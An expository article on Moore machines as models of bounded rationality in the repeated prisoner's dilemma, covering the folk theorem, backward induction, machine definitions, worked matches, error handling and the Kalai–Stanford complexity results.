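# Moore machines as models of bounded rationality in repeated games

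## Repeated games and the problem of limited players

A repeated game models people who face the same choice together again and again and can base each decision on what happened before. Game theorists have used such games since the 1950s to study threats, promises, revenge and cooperation. In the standard version, a player can remember every past round and follow any plan, however complex. From the 1980s onwards, some theorists replaced this unlimited player with a Moore machine, which has a finite set of internal states, each tied to an action, and a rule for moving from one state to the next. The states hold all that the player remembers of the past, so a theorist can model a limited player by capping the number of states or reducing the player's payoff for each one. The standard theory comes first here because the effects of these limits are visible only by comparison with it.

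### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Most work on machines uses one example, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from the chapter on complexity in *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994). A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

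In a repeated game, the same two people play many times, and each sees what the other did after every round. The one-round game is called the stage game, and the list of all actions taken so far is the history. A strategy specifies an action after every possible history, so the number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If each player has two actions, a strategy for two rounds needs five instructions, one for the first round and one for each of the four ways it can turn out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 strategies. Three rounds give 2²¹, or just over two million. Abraham Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for the dilemma played a hundred times has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

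Players also need a way to compare one stream of payoffs with another, and the literature mostly uses two. Under discounting, a payoff counts for less the later it comes. A stream v₁, v₂, v₃, … is worth

(1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …),

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 the more patient the player. The factor (1 − δ) in front puts the total on the same scale as a single round, so that 3 in every round is worth 3. The other method takes the long-run average: add up the payoffs of the first T rounds, divide by T, and let T grow without limit.

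The long-run average and the discounted average can give very different values for the same stream of payoffs. A player who gets 0 for a thousand rounds and 3 in every round after that has a long-run average of 3, because no finite number of rounds affects it. With δ = 0.99, the discounted average is about 0.0001. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that the long-run average looks strange at first sight, and give nationalist struggles as a case where people seem to value the distant future above everything that comes before it.

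### Why patient players can cooperate, and do much else besides

Suppose both players follow the grim strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Each player then gets 3 in every round. A player who deviates by defecting gets 5 in that round but at most 1 in each later round, because the opponent always defects from then on. Counted from the round of the defection, the payoffs 5, 1, 1, 1, … have a discounted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. Defecting therefore brings no gain as long as 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. A player who cares about the long-run average never gains by defecting, because it lowers that average from 3 to at most 1.

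So a pair of grim players is in Nash equilibrium when both are patient enough. But Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from switching plans at the start, so a plan can still include a threat that the player would not want to carry out when the time came. Subgame perfection is stricter, requiring each player's plan to be a best reply to the other's after every history, including histories the plans would never produce. Grim as stated above fails this test, because a player who has defected by mistake is still due to cooperate in the next round, when the opponent has already begun to punish. Osborne and Rubinstein write the rule so that a defection by either player sets off the punishment. That version passes, because once the punishment starts, each player expects the other to defect forever and can do no better than defect.

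In other games punishing can hurt the punisher, and theorists then need more elaborate strategies to make the threat credible. Osborne and Rubinstein work through several, in which players punish for a limited time and then return to normal, punish anyone who fails to punish, or reward those who punished as they should.

The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the dilemma it is 1, because a player can get at most 1 against an opponent who always defects, and the opponent has no harsher punishment. No equilibrium gives a player less than their minmax payoff, because the player could always switch to the best one-round reply to whatever the opponent is about to do.

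By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone had published a proof. Payoffs are feasible if the players can average them over time by mixing the four outcomes in some proportion. The result is slightly weaker with discounting. Each player must get strictly more than the minmax payoff, and the players can come as close as they like to the target payoffs if δ is near enough to 1.

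The proof uses the same idea as grim. The players follow a cycle of outcomes that gives the right average payoffs, and anyone who departs from it gets the minmax payoff from then on. The cycle need not be fair. For example, the players could repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, and then player 1 defects for two rounds while player 2 still cooperates. Player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the second round of mutual cooperation, just before the two bad rounds. At δ = 0.9, continuing the cycle from that point is worth about 1.51 to player 2, while defecting and being punished is worth 1.4. Player 2 therefore keeps to the cycle, and the same holds for any δ above roughly 0.87.

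The first puzzle is that the argument that explains how selfish people can cooperate also explains a lopsided arrangement like this one, permanent mutual defection, and endless outcomes in between. Osborne and Rubinstein call the set of equilibrium outcomes "huge" and concede that equilibrium here "lacks predictive power". They think the theory's real achievement is in the kinds of social norm that the strategies reveal. But the folk theorem requires only that the strategies form an equilibrium. It leaves to informal judgement whether anyone could plausibly follow them.

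### What a known last round does

Suppose instead that both players know the game will end after round 100. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so each defects, whatever has happened before. In round 99 nothing a player does can change what happens in round 100, so each defects there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to round 1. Each player ends with a total of 100, whereas steady cooperation would have brought 300.

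Requiring only Nash equilibrium, rather than subgame perfection, makes no difference to what the players do in the dilemma. If they cooperated at all in equilibrium, there would be a last round in which somebody cooperated. That player could gain by defecting in that round. The opponent could not punish the defection, because every remaining round was already going to bring mutual defection, and a player who keeps defecting gets at least 1 in each round. So neither player ever cooperates in equilibrium.

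Experiments have commonly found, however, that people who play a fixed number of rounds achieve some cooperation. The second puzzle, after the excess of equilibria in the infinite game, is therefore that theory predicts too little cooperation in the finite one. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explain this cooperation by incomplete information. If a player is not quite sure of the other's options, motives or way of behaving, it can be rational to cooperate for part of the game.

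Osborne and Rubinstein disagree in their own textbook about whether the finite game is the right model of those experiments. Rubinstein thinks that subjects told to play twenty rounds mostly ignore the last one until it is close, so the infinite game describes their reasoning better. Osborne replies that the infinite game is consistent with so many outcomes that its agreement with any one of them is uninteresting. He attributes the problem to backward induction and expects some variant of the finite game to give a better account. His objection to the infinite game carries weight, but the variant still has to be specified.

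### Simon and the limits of the player

All these arguments assume a player who can reason far better than any real person. To check that a pair of plans is an equilibrium, the player has to compare each plan with every alternative, and the hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has too many alternatives for anyone to list.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, had been arguing since the mid-1950s that economists should take the limits of real decision makers seriously. In his account, which he called bounded rationality, people want to achieve their own goals but have limited powers of memory and calculation in a very complicated world. His 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, however the person came to choose it. It is procedurally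 rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

Simon's example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Given the price and contents of each food, there is one substantively rational answer, and an economist can work it out without knowing any psychology. Someone interested in procedural rationality would ask what method a person or computer used to find the diet and how much effort it took. In many problems, the effort determines which methods are practical. A salesman who wants the shortest tour of many cities could in principle compare every route, but the number of routes grows too fast with the number of cities. Chess also has too many possibilities to search them all, and Simon reports that expert players usually look at fewer than 100 branches before a move and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

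Economists were slow to build this into their models. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two reasons: procedures are hard to write into formal models, and there is no single natural theory of them. He preferred to work with "somewhat artificial models" rather than wait for psychologists to supply a satisfactory description. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, argues that a model of bounded rationality must spell out a procedure of reasoning. He considers a model bad if people in it merely break some rule of rationality, with no account of the reasoning that leads them to break it.

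### Running a rule and finding it

A limited player may have trouble carrying out a rule, because doing so requires keeping track of the past and reacting correctly. This effort is called the implementation cost. The player may also have trouble working out which rule is best. That effort, usually of a different kind, is called the computation cost.

Grim is much easier to follow than to justify. A player following it need only remember whether the opponent has ever defected. To know that Grim is a best reply to itself, the player needs the calculation with δ given earlier and an argument that covers every other strategy. Other strategies are easy to choose but hard to follow. For example, a player given a long fixed sequence of moves by an adviser doesn't have to think about what to choose, but needs a good memory to carry it out.

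Most of the machine models deal only with implementation cost. Rubinstein's 1986 paper explicitly treats rules as costly to operate and leaves out the cost of computing the best rule. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that the player's problem has in a sense become harder, since the player must weigh payoff against simplicity instead of considering payoff alone, and that the model places no limit on the ability to solve this problem. The player in these models can therefore work out the best plan, however hard that is, but has to carry it out with a simple machine. This covers only part of what Simon had in mind, because his examples of the diet, the salesman and the chess player are all about the difficulty of finding an answer.

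### How machines entered game theory

The idea of using finite machines from computer science came some years before the first results. Rubinstein traces it to Thomas Marschak and C. B. McGuire's unpublished 1971 lecture notes on economic models of organisations, and to Robert Aumann's 1981 survey of repeated games, which suggested machines for repeated play in particular. At about the same time, Roy Radner, Stephen Smale and Edward Green were trying other approaches that, by Rubinstein's account, used bounded rationality to explain cooperation. Radner let players settle for strategies that were almost best replies. Smale let them remember only a kind of average of past payoffs. Green, whose 1982 paper Rubinstein considers the closest to his own, attached costs to a restricted class of strategies in the finite game.

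Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) addressed the puzzle of why players would cooperate when they know which round is last. It showed that capping the complexity of each player's strategies can restore cooperation, even when the cap is very large. The players still maximise their payoffs and know everything about the game, so Neyman, unlike Kreps and his co-authors, does not need to assume that they are uncertain about their opponent.

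Rubinstein's 1986 paper studies the infinitely repeated game, which has too many equilibria. Restricting players to finite machines does not solve this problem. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, proves that the folk theorem still holds under that restriction, because a player needs only finitely many states to follow an agreed cycle and punish anyone who deviates. The 1986 paper also assumes that players prefer machines with fewer states when payoffs are equal. Under this assumption, two grim-trigger machines are no longer in equilibrium, because either player could remove the unused punishment state without lowering their payoff.

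## What a Moore machine is and how it plays

In every round, a Moore machine plays the action assigned to its current state, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. Osborne and Rubinstein intend the machine as an abstraction of the process by which a player carries out a strategy.

Formally, a machine for one player consists of four objects, (Q, q⁰, f, τ):

- Q is a finite set of states.
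- q⁰ is the state in which the machine starts.
- f is the output function. For each state q, it gives the action f(q) that the machine plays there.
- τ is the transition function. For each state q and each action b of the opponent, it gives the next state, τ(q, b).

The machine starts in state q¹ = q⁰. In round t it plays f(qᵗ), where qᵗ is its state in that round. If the opponent plays bᵗ, the machine's state in round t + 1 is τ(qᵗ, bᵗ). When two machines play each other, these rules determine every action in the game. The starting states determine the actions in round 1, those states and actions determine the states in round 2, and so on.

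The output function alone determines which action a machine plays in each state, so the names of the states make no difference. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, a machine does not have to cooperate in a state labelled "cooperative".

Defining a two-state machine for the prisoner's dilemma requires choosing two actions and four transitions, with two options for each. With the starting state fixed, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible machines, and many of them play identically. By comparison, a player has over two million strategies for just three rounds.

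### Moore's machine and Mealy's

The Moore machine is named after Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician and computer scientist. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Moore asked what an experimenter could work out about a device's states by feeding it a sequence of symbols and recording the sequence it produces, without looking inside. A player facing a machine in a repeated game has a similar problem, because the player sees the machine's actions but not its states.

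George Mealy proposed a slightly different machine in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955), which came out before Moore's paper but drew on his work. Chang (1963) explains in *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey* that the present output depends only on the present state in Moore's model, but also on the present input in Mealy's. Chang adds that some engineers called Moore's model "input-independent", and warns readers not to take the name too literally. The input still affects the next state, and therefore later outputs.

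Players in the dilemma choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's action until the next round. A Moore machine has this delay built in. A Mealy machine could also play the game if its input in each round were the opponent's action from the previous round, and it would sometimes need fewer states. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A Mealy machine can do this with one state by repeating its input, provided that its input for round 1 is set to C. A Moore machine needs two states because it can respond to the opponent's last action only through its state.

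Chang reports Cadden's proof that each model can describe every system the other can. So the choice between them affects how many states a strategy needs, but not which strategies are available.

### Four machines for the prisoner's dilemma

The table below gives four machines in full. The first state in each group is the starting state.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
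|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | c | C | c | c |
| Tit-for-tat | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | c | d |
| Grim | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | d | d |
| Three-round punisher | n | C | n | p₁ |
| | p₁ | D | p₂ | p₂ |
| | p₂ | D | p₃ | p₃ |
| | p₃ | D | n | n |

The machine that always cooperates has only one state to be in, so nothing the opponent does can change its behaviour.

Tit-for-tat and Grim have the same states, actions and initial state, and their transitions differ in a single entry. If the opponent cooperates while the machine is in state d, tit-for-tat returns to c and Grim stays in d. Grim's state d is absorbing, meaning that no action by the opponent can move the machine out of it.

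The three-round punisher cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for three rounds and returns to cooperation. The opponent's behaviour has no effect during those three rounds, so the last two columns are the same for p₁, p₂ and p₃.

Rubinstein notes that this strategy needs at least four states. Suppose the opponent defects once and then always cooperates. The machine has to play D three times and then return to C. If it were in the same state in two of the punishing rounds, it would play the same sequence of actions after both, since the opponent's actions are also the same. But the number of defections left differs between those rounds. The punishment therefore needs three states, and cooperation needs a fourth because it requires a different action.

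### A match, round by round

Player 1 now uses the three-round punisher against a machine that alternates between C and D. The alternator has two states, a and b. It starts in a, plays C in a and D in b, and switches states every round whatever the opponent does.

| Round | Punisher's state | Alternator's state | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | a | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | n | b | C, D | 0, 5 |
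| 3 | p₁ | a | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | p₂ | b | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | p₃ | a | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | n | b | C, D | 0, 5 |

In round 1 both machines cooperate. The punisher stays in n and the alternator moves to b. In round 2 the alternator defects while the punisher cooperates, which sends the punisher to p₁ and starts three rounds of punishment. The alternator defects again in round 4, but the punisher moves from p₂ to p₃ whatever the alternator does.

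In round 6 the punisher is back in n and the alternator is in b, as in round 2. Rounds 2 to 5 therefore repeat forever: (C, D), (D, C), (D, D), (D, C). The punisher gets 0 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 every four rounds, an average of 2.75 per round. The alternator gets 5 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 6, an average of 1.5, but would have averaged 3 by cooperating throughout.

The punisher also does slightly worse than it would under steady cooperation. It returns to cooperation once every four rounds, and because the alternator defects every second round, each return coincides with another defection.

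The machines never return to their round 1 pair of states, so round 1 is the introductory phase, the play before the cycle begins. If the alternator had started in b, the match would have had no introductory phase, because the machines would have begun in the cycle's first pair of states.

### Why play must end in a cycle

Every match between two finite machines ends in a cycle. If one machine has m states and the other has n, then in any round they are in one of m × n possible pairs of states. The current pair determines both actions, and therefore the next pair. So if a pair recurs, everything that followed it the first time follows again.

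There are only mn different pairs, so at least one must appear twice in the first mn + 1 rounds. The introductory phase and one full cycle therefore last at most mn rounds in total. Neyman gives the same argument for any number of players, with the product of the machines' sizes as the limit on the cycle's length.

In the match above, the limit is 4 × 2 = 8, and the machines pass through five of the eight pairs. Some machines reach the limit. For example, when a three-state machine plays C, C, D in rotation against the alternator, the two go through all six pairs before repeating.

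The long-run average always exists as a result. Suppose the introductory phase lasts s rounds and gives a player S in total, and each cycle lasts L rounds and gives P. After k complete cycles the player's average is

(S + kP) / (s + kL),

which approaches P/L as k grows. Stopping partway through a cycle changes the total by a limited amount, and dividing by more and more rounds makes that difference disappear. Rubinstein can therefore define a player's payoff simply as the average over the cycle.

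If strategies are unrestricted, the players' average payoffs might never converge. For example, suppose both players cooperate for one round, defect for two, cooperate for four, defect for eight, and keep doubling. Each block is long enough to pull the average well towards its own payoff, so the average keeps swinging between about 1.67 and 2.33. Two finite machines cannot produce this sequence, because it never settles into a repeating cycle.

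With discounting, the introductory phase counts. At δ = 0.9, the discounted average payoff is about 2.64 for the punisher and 1.82 for the alternator, compared with long-run averages of 2.75 and 1.5. The alternator gains from discounting because it gets 3 and 5 in the first two rounds, which carry the most weight.

### Own actions, mistakes and chance

Osborne and Rubinstein use two definitions of a machine. In their chapter on complexity, the transition function takes only the opponent's action as its input, as it does here. In their earlier chapter on repeated games, it takes both players' actions, because a strategy in the standard theory must specify the player's action even after the player has departed from the strategy.

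The extra input can make a difference only if a machine can play an action other than f(q), the one its state prescribes. Otherwise, the state already determines the machine's own action.

Ioannou and Nompelis (2009) studied machines that make two kinds of error. In an action-implementation error, the machine plays the wrong action. In a perception error, it registers the opponent's action wrongly and may move to the wrong state. They simulated the evolution of machines in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperative machines became less likely to evolve as errors became more likely.

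The example machines show how much damage one error can do. Suppose two copies of the same machine are cooperating when player 1's machine registers a single C as a D, and neither machine makes another mistake.

| Both players use | What follows the error | Long-run average for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation continues | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | (D, C), (C, D), repeated | 2.5 |
| Three-round punisher | (D, C), (D, D), (D, D), (C, D), repeated | 1.75 |
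| Grim | (D, C) once, then (D, D) forever | 1 |

The punisher produces this result, even though its punishments are supposed to end, because player 1's machine starts punishing one round before player 2's. When player 1's machine returns to cooperation, player 2's still has one round of defection left, which sets off a new punishment.

Letting the machines take both players' actions as inputs solves this problem when a machine plays the wrong action by mistake. The modified punisher leaves n after any outcome other than (C, C), including one in which it defected itself. If player 2's machine then defects by mistake, both machines enter p₁ together, defect for three rounds and return to cooperation together. The change does not help with a perception error, because the two machines then register different outcomes and start punishing at different times.

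If errors can happen in any round, the machines need not settle into a fixed cycle. The pair of states follows a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each possible next pair depends only on the current pair. Long-run averages still exist because the number of pairs is finite, but in some cases which average the players get depends on chance.

Suppose two tit-for-tat machines each have the same independent chance of a perception error in every round. Without errors, no two of the four pairs of states lead to the same next pair. Errors change the next pair with the same probabilities whichever pair the machines are in. Over time, each pair therefore comes up in a quarter of the rounds, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This holds however small the chance of error, as long as it is not zero, but the average takes longer to settle when errors are rare.

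A designer can also build chance into a machine. In a machine with random actions, the output function gives each state a probability of cooperating instead of a definite action. With random transitions, the same state and input can lead to different next states.

Random transitions can reduce the number of states a machine needs. For example, a two-state machine can start to defect when the opponent does, then return to cooperation with probability 1/3 after each round of punishment. Its punishments last three rounds on average, like those of the four-state punisher, but neither player can predict when a particular one will end.

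Chance can also enter before play begins. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) call a probability distribution over ordinary machines a mixed automaton. The player draws one machine at the start and uses it for the whole game, so an opponent may be able to learn which one it is. For example, if a player draws either "always cooperate" or "always defect" with equal probability, the opponent can predict every later action from the first. A one-state machine that cooperates with probability 1/2 in every round looks the same in round 1, but its second action is independent of its first. Since play after the draw involves no further chance, each possible pair of machines still ends in a cycle, and the expected long-run average payoff exists.

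### How a state uses the past without storing it

A machine keeps no list of earlier rounds. After each round, the transition function combines the old state with the opponent's latest action to give a new state, and the machine has no further use for the action itself. Neyman writes the state after a sequence of opponent's actions b₁, …, bₜ by repeating this step:

τ(q, b₁, …, bₜ) = τ(τ(q, b₁, …, bₜ₋₁), bₜ).

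Many different histories lead to the same state, so a state stands for a class of histories. The machine plays the same action after every history in the class, and its later actions are also the same if the opponent's later actions are the same.

After ten rounds, for instance, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of the opponent's actions. Tit-for-tat divides them by the last action, with 512 in each class. Grim puts the one sequence with no defections in one class and the remaining 1,023 in the other.

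The classes can be less obvious. The three-round punisher is in state n after four cooperations in a row. It is also in n after four defections in a row, because the first defection starts the punishment and the next three have no effect. At that point, the machine treats an opponent who cooperated in all four rounds the same as one who defected in all four.

Two histories can belong to different classes even if the machine plays the same action after both. The punisher defects in both p₁ and p₃, but in p₁ it has two more defections to come and in p₃ it has none. Ehud Kalai and William Stanford use this idea to measure complexity in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (1988). They count the different strategies that a plan can leave the player with across all possible histories, and observe that this number equals the number of states in the smallest machine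 that can carry out the plan. For Grim the number is two, because every history leaves the player with either Grim itself or permanent defection.

Rubinstein writes that a player's memory is "embedded in the name of the state". A machine does not even keep track of the round number unless its states record it. The punisher can count to three because it has three states for counting, but it cannot distinguish its first punishment from its fiftieth.

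Some simple rules require infinitely many states, so no finite machine can play them. One example is to cooperate whenever the opponent has cooperated at least as often as defected. An opponent with a lead of five cooperations over defections can defect five times before the player stops cooperating, while one with a lead of six can defect six times. The machine must therefore be in different states after these two histories. The same is true for every other lead, and the lead can grow without limit.

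## How a machine differs from a complete contingent plan

A complete contingent plan, which standard game theory calls a strategy, lists an instruction for every possible history. A Moore machine generates actions during play, and for many strategies it is shorthand for the full list. But no finite machine can represent some lists, and the usual kind of machine leaves out instructions that subgame perfection depends on.

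### Counting plans and machines

A strategy for three rounds of the dilemma has 21 instructions: one for round 1, four for round 2 and sixteen for round 3. This gives the earlier figure of 2²¹, or 2,097,152, strategies.

Most of these instructions are never used. A player who follows a strategy that starts with C never reaches a history that begins with their own D, but the strategy must still name an action for every such history. A reduced strategy drops these instructions. Since the plan fixes the player's own moves, only the opponent's moves can vary, and Neyman treats a reduced strategy as a function of those moves alone. It has one instruction for round 1, two for round 2 and four for round 3, seven in total, so there are 2⁷ = 128 reduced strategies. Each one stands for 2¹⁴ = 16,384 full strategies, which differ only in the fourteen unused instructions. Osborne and Rubinstein point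 out that reduced strategies would be enough if Nash equilibrium were the only solution concept of interest, because the unused instructions cannot affect the outcome.

Machines with at most two states can carry out far fewer plans. In 32 of the 64 two-state machines counted earlier, both states have the same action, so the machine always cooperates or always defects. In another eight, the actions differ but the machine never leaves its starting state, so its play is also constant. The remaining 24 all play differently from one another, which makes 26 distinct plans including the two constant ones.

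| | Three rounds | A hundred rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Histories that need an instruction | 21 | about 5.4 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Full strategies | 2,097,152 | a number with about 1.6 × 10⁵⁹ digits |
| Reduced strategies | 128 | a number with about 3.8 × 10²⁹ digits |
| Strategies for machines with at most two states | 26 | 26 |

The last row is the same in both columns, and would be the same for the infinite game, because three rounds are enough to tell any two of these strategies apart. Round 2 shows where a machine goes from its starting state, and round 3 shows where it goes from the other state.

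The 102 reduced strategies that two-state machines cannot implement include some very simple ones, such as cooperating in rounds 1 and 2 and defecting in round 3, whatever the opponent does. A machine needs a third state to play this strategy because it must distinguish round 2 from round 1. Four states are enough for any of the 128 reduced strategies. The machine uses one state in round 1 and one for each of the opponent's possible first moves in round 2. It needs at most one more to make both actions available in round 3, and its transitions after that do not matter.

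Neyman's comparison with the letters in all the world's books holds even for the reduced strategies of the hundred-round game, so dropping the unused instructions does little to make the game manageable. Limiting the number of states helps much more. There are 2ᵐ × m²ᵐ machines with m states and a fixed starting state. For ten states this is about 10²³, which has only 24 digits, and many of these machines play identically.

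### One state for each continuation

The exact connection between strategies and machines depends on continuations. A continuation is the plan that remains after the opponent has made some moves. If σ is a reduced strategy and h is a sequence of the opponent's moves, the continuation of σ after h is the strategy that responds to any further sequence w as σ responds to h followed by w. Grim has two continuations, itself and permanent defection.

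The smallest machine that carries out a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has different continuations. Neyman states this without proof and counts only the histories in which the player has followed the strategy.

A machine that carries out σ needs at least as many states as σ has different continuations. The machine's current state determines how it will respond to everything the opponent does from then on, so if σ continues differently after two sequences of the opponent's moves, those sequences must lead to different states.

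*That many states are enough.* Build a machine with one state for each continuation:

- The starting state is σ itself.
- In each state, the machine plays the first action of that continuation.
- If the opponent then plays b, the machine moves to whatever continuation remains after b.

The last rule is unambiguous because if two histories have the same continuation, they still do after the opponent makes the same move in each. After any history h, the machine is in the state for the continuation of σ after h. It plays that continuation's first action, which is the action σ prescribes after h, so the machine carries out σ.

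Computer scientists use essentially the same argument to prove the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite machines that recognise strings of symbols.

Applying the construction to Grim gives the two-state machine in the earlier table. Tit-for-tat also has two continuations, itself and a version that starts with D. The three-round punisher has four: the original plan, and the plans with three, two or one rounds of defection left.

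For strategies like these, the shorthand view is right, because the smallest machine stores each continuation once and anyone with it can rebuild the whole reduced strategy. A machine can also have more states than it needs, like the 40 two-state machines that play a constant action. The difference matters if each state reduces the player's payoff.

### Strategies with no finite machine

No finite machine can carry out a strategy that has infinitely many continuations. One example is the earlier rule of defecting whenever the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. Each possible lead of cooperations over defections gives a different continuation.

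A rule can have this property even if it ignores the opponent's actions. Suppose a player cooperates in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and defects in all the others. The wait for the next cooperation keeps getting longer, so the continuation is different after each one. No finite machine can therefore play this rule, even though a person could explain it in a sentence.

Finite machines cannot carry out most strategies for the infinite game, in the sense that they can carry out only a countable number of them. All finite machines fit in a single list that starts with the one-state machines, then those with two states, and so on. Suppose a strategy ignores the opponent and in round n plays the opposite of what the nth machine would play in that round against an opponent who always cooperates. This strategy differs from every machine on the list in at least one round against that opponent. The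 same argument works for any list of strategies, so no list can contain them all.

If the game has a fixed last round, a finite machine can carry out any complete contingent plan, because there are only finitely many sequences of moves to respond to. The machine may still need an enormous number of states.

### After the player's own mistake

The basic machine reads only the opponent's actions, so it has no separate instructions for what to do after its own mistakes. If it plays the wrong action, it carries on as if it had played the right one.

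This is why basic Grim is not subgame perfect. After a mistaken defection, the player gets 0 in the next round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 0.9 at δ = 0.9, whereas defecting immediately would be worth 1.

Osborne and Rubinstein use a version of Grim that punishes a defection by either player, which avoids the problem and still needs only two states. The two versions play identically against any opponent as long as neither makes a mistake, so they are the same reduced strategy but different full strategies.

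Repairing tit-for-tat takes an extra state. If player 1 defects once by mistake, two basic tit-for-tat machines then alternate between (C, D) and (D, C). Player 2 retaliates first and gets 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which is worth 5/(1 + δ), or about 2.63 at δ = 0.9. Player 2 would do better to overlook the mistake and cooperate, which would restore mutual cooperation and give player 2 a payoff of 3.

The machine below solves this by keeping track of who is at fault. Each outcome lists the machine's own action first.

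| State | Action | After (C, C) | After (C, D) | After (D, C) | After (D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g: nobody at fault | C | g | o | m | g |
| o: opponent at fault | D | g | o | g | o |
| m: machine itself at fault | C | g | g | m | m |

A player at fault stays at fault until they cooperate. Suppose both players use this machine and player 1 defects by mistake. Player 1 enters m and player 2 enters o. In the next round player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects in retaliation, and both return to g. Player 1 does not retaliate in turn. Game theorists call this kind of rule contrite tit-for-tat.

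At δ = 0.9, nobody gains by departing from the plan for one round in any state:

| Player's situation | Following the plan | Departing once |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is at fault | 3 | 2.93 |
| The player is at fault | 2.7 | 2.53 |
| The opponent is at fault | 3.2 | 3 |

With discounting, if no one-round departure pays after any history, no longer departure pays either. Two of these machines are therefore in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

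A player who makes no mistakes never enters state m, and without m the machine is ordinary tit-for-tat. The smallest machine for the reduced strategy therefore has two states, while the smallest for the full strategy has three. Similarly, a player who always cooperates needs one state, but needs two if the full plan is to defect forever after they defect by mistake.

A machine that reads both players' actions can still specify a punishment that its player has no reason to carry out. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) gives an example in which player 2 loses more from mutual defection than from cooperating with a defector. Two Grim players who react to defections by either side are in Nash equilibrium if they are patient enough. But once player 1 has defected, player 2 would rather keep cooperating than punish.

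### Approximating equilibria with finite machines

Kalai and Stanford show that, with discounting, restricting players to finite machines rules out very little in the way of important equilibria, even though most strategies have no finite machine. They also count continuations after histories in which the player has departed from the plan, so their machines must read both players' actions. Under this count, the contrite machine has a complexity of three.

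Kalai and Stanford's result uses a weaker form of equilibrium, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. An ε-equilibrium is subgame perfect if this holds after every history. They prove that for any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any ε above zero, finite machines can carry out a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs.

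One way to see why is to group subgame-perfect equilibria by their payoffs. Each equilibrium gives the players a pair of payoffs, which is a point in the plane. We can cover these points with small squares and choose one equilibrium for each square that contains a point. Each chosen equilibrium becomes a state, in which the players take that equilibrium's first actions. Whatever the players actually do, the chosen equilibrium's continuation is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Play then moves to the state for the square containing the continuation's payoffs.

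Each move replaces the continuation with another equilibrium with almost the same payoffs. The total error stays bounded because discounting shrinks the later errors. If the squares are small enough, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history.

The resulting machines are finite, but they may be huge. In the dilemma with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this argument requires squares with sides of 1/1800. Each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 1 and 4⅓, so there could be up to 36 million squares. A more careful construction might need far fewer states. But the theorem doesn't limit the machines' size, so it gives little reason to think that players with small memories can achieve the same results.

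Burkov and Chaib-draa use the theorem to find strategies for artificial agents, which have finite memory. They put both players' strategies into one machine, with a pair of actions for each state. This works because both players see the same outcomes and can track the same state.

Kalai and Stanford also find that, for a broad class of two-player games, both players' strategies must be equally complex in any subgame-perfect equilibrium that is robust to the discount factor. In the simplest case, each player always has a single best action, which depends only on which continuation the opponent's strategy has reached. Each player therefore needs no more continuations than the opponent has, so the two numbers are equal. For example, two Grim players have two states each, and two contrite players have three each. The model has no penalty for extra states, so the equality follows from best replies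 alone.

### What a player with a machine forgets

In the standard repeated game, players know the whole history, including their own past actions. Osborne and Rubinstein interpret a game between machines as a game with imperfect recall. A player has perfect recall if, in any two histories they cannot tell apart, they received the same information and took the same actions in the same order. Machines often violate this condition. For example, the three-round punisher is in state n after four rounds of mutual cooperation, but also after cooperating once and then defecting three times. From the state alone, a player using this machine cannot tell whether they have just been cooperating or punishing.

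Osborne and Rubinstein's examples of imperfect recall include a player who cannot tell whether they have already made a choice. Grim's state d resembles this case because it is the same in the first round of punishment as in the thousandth.

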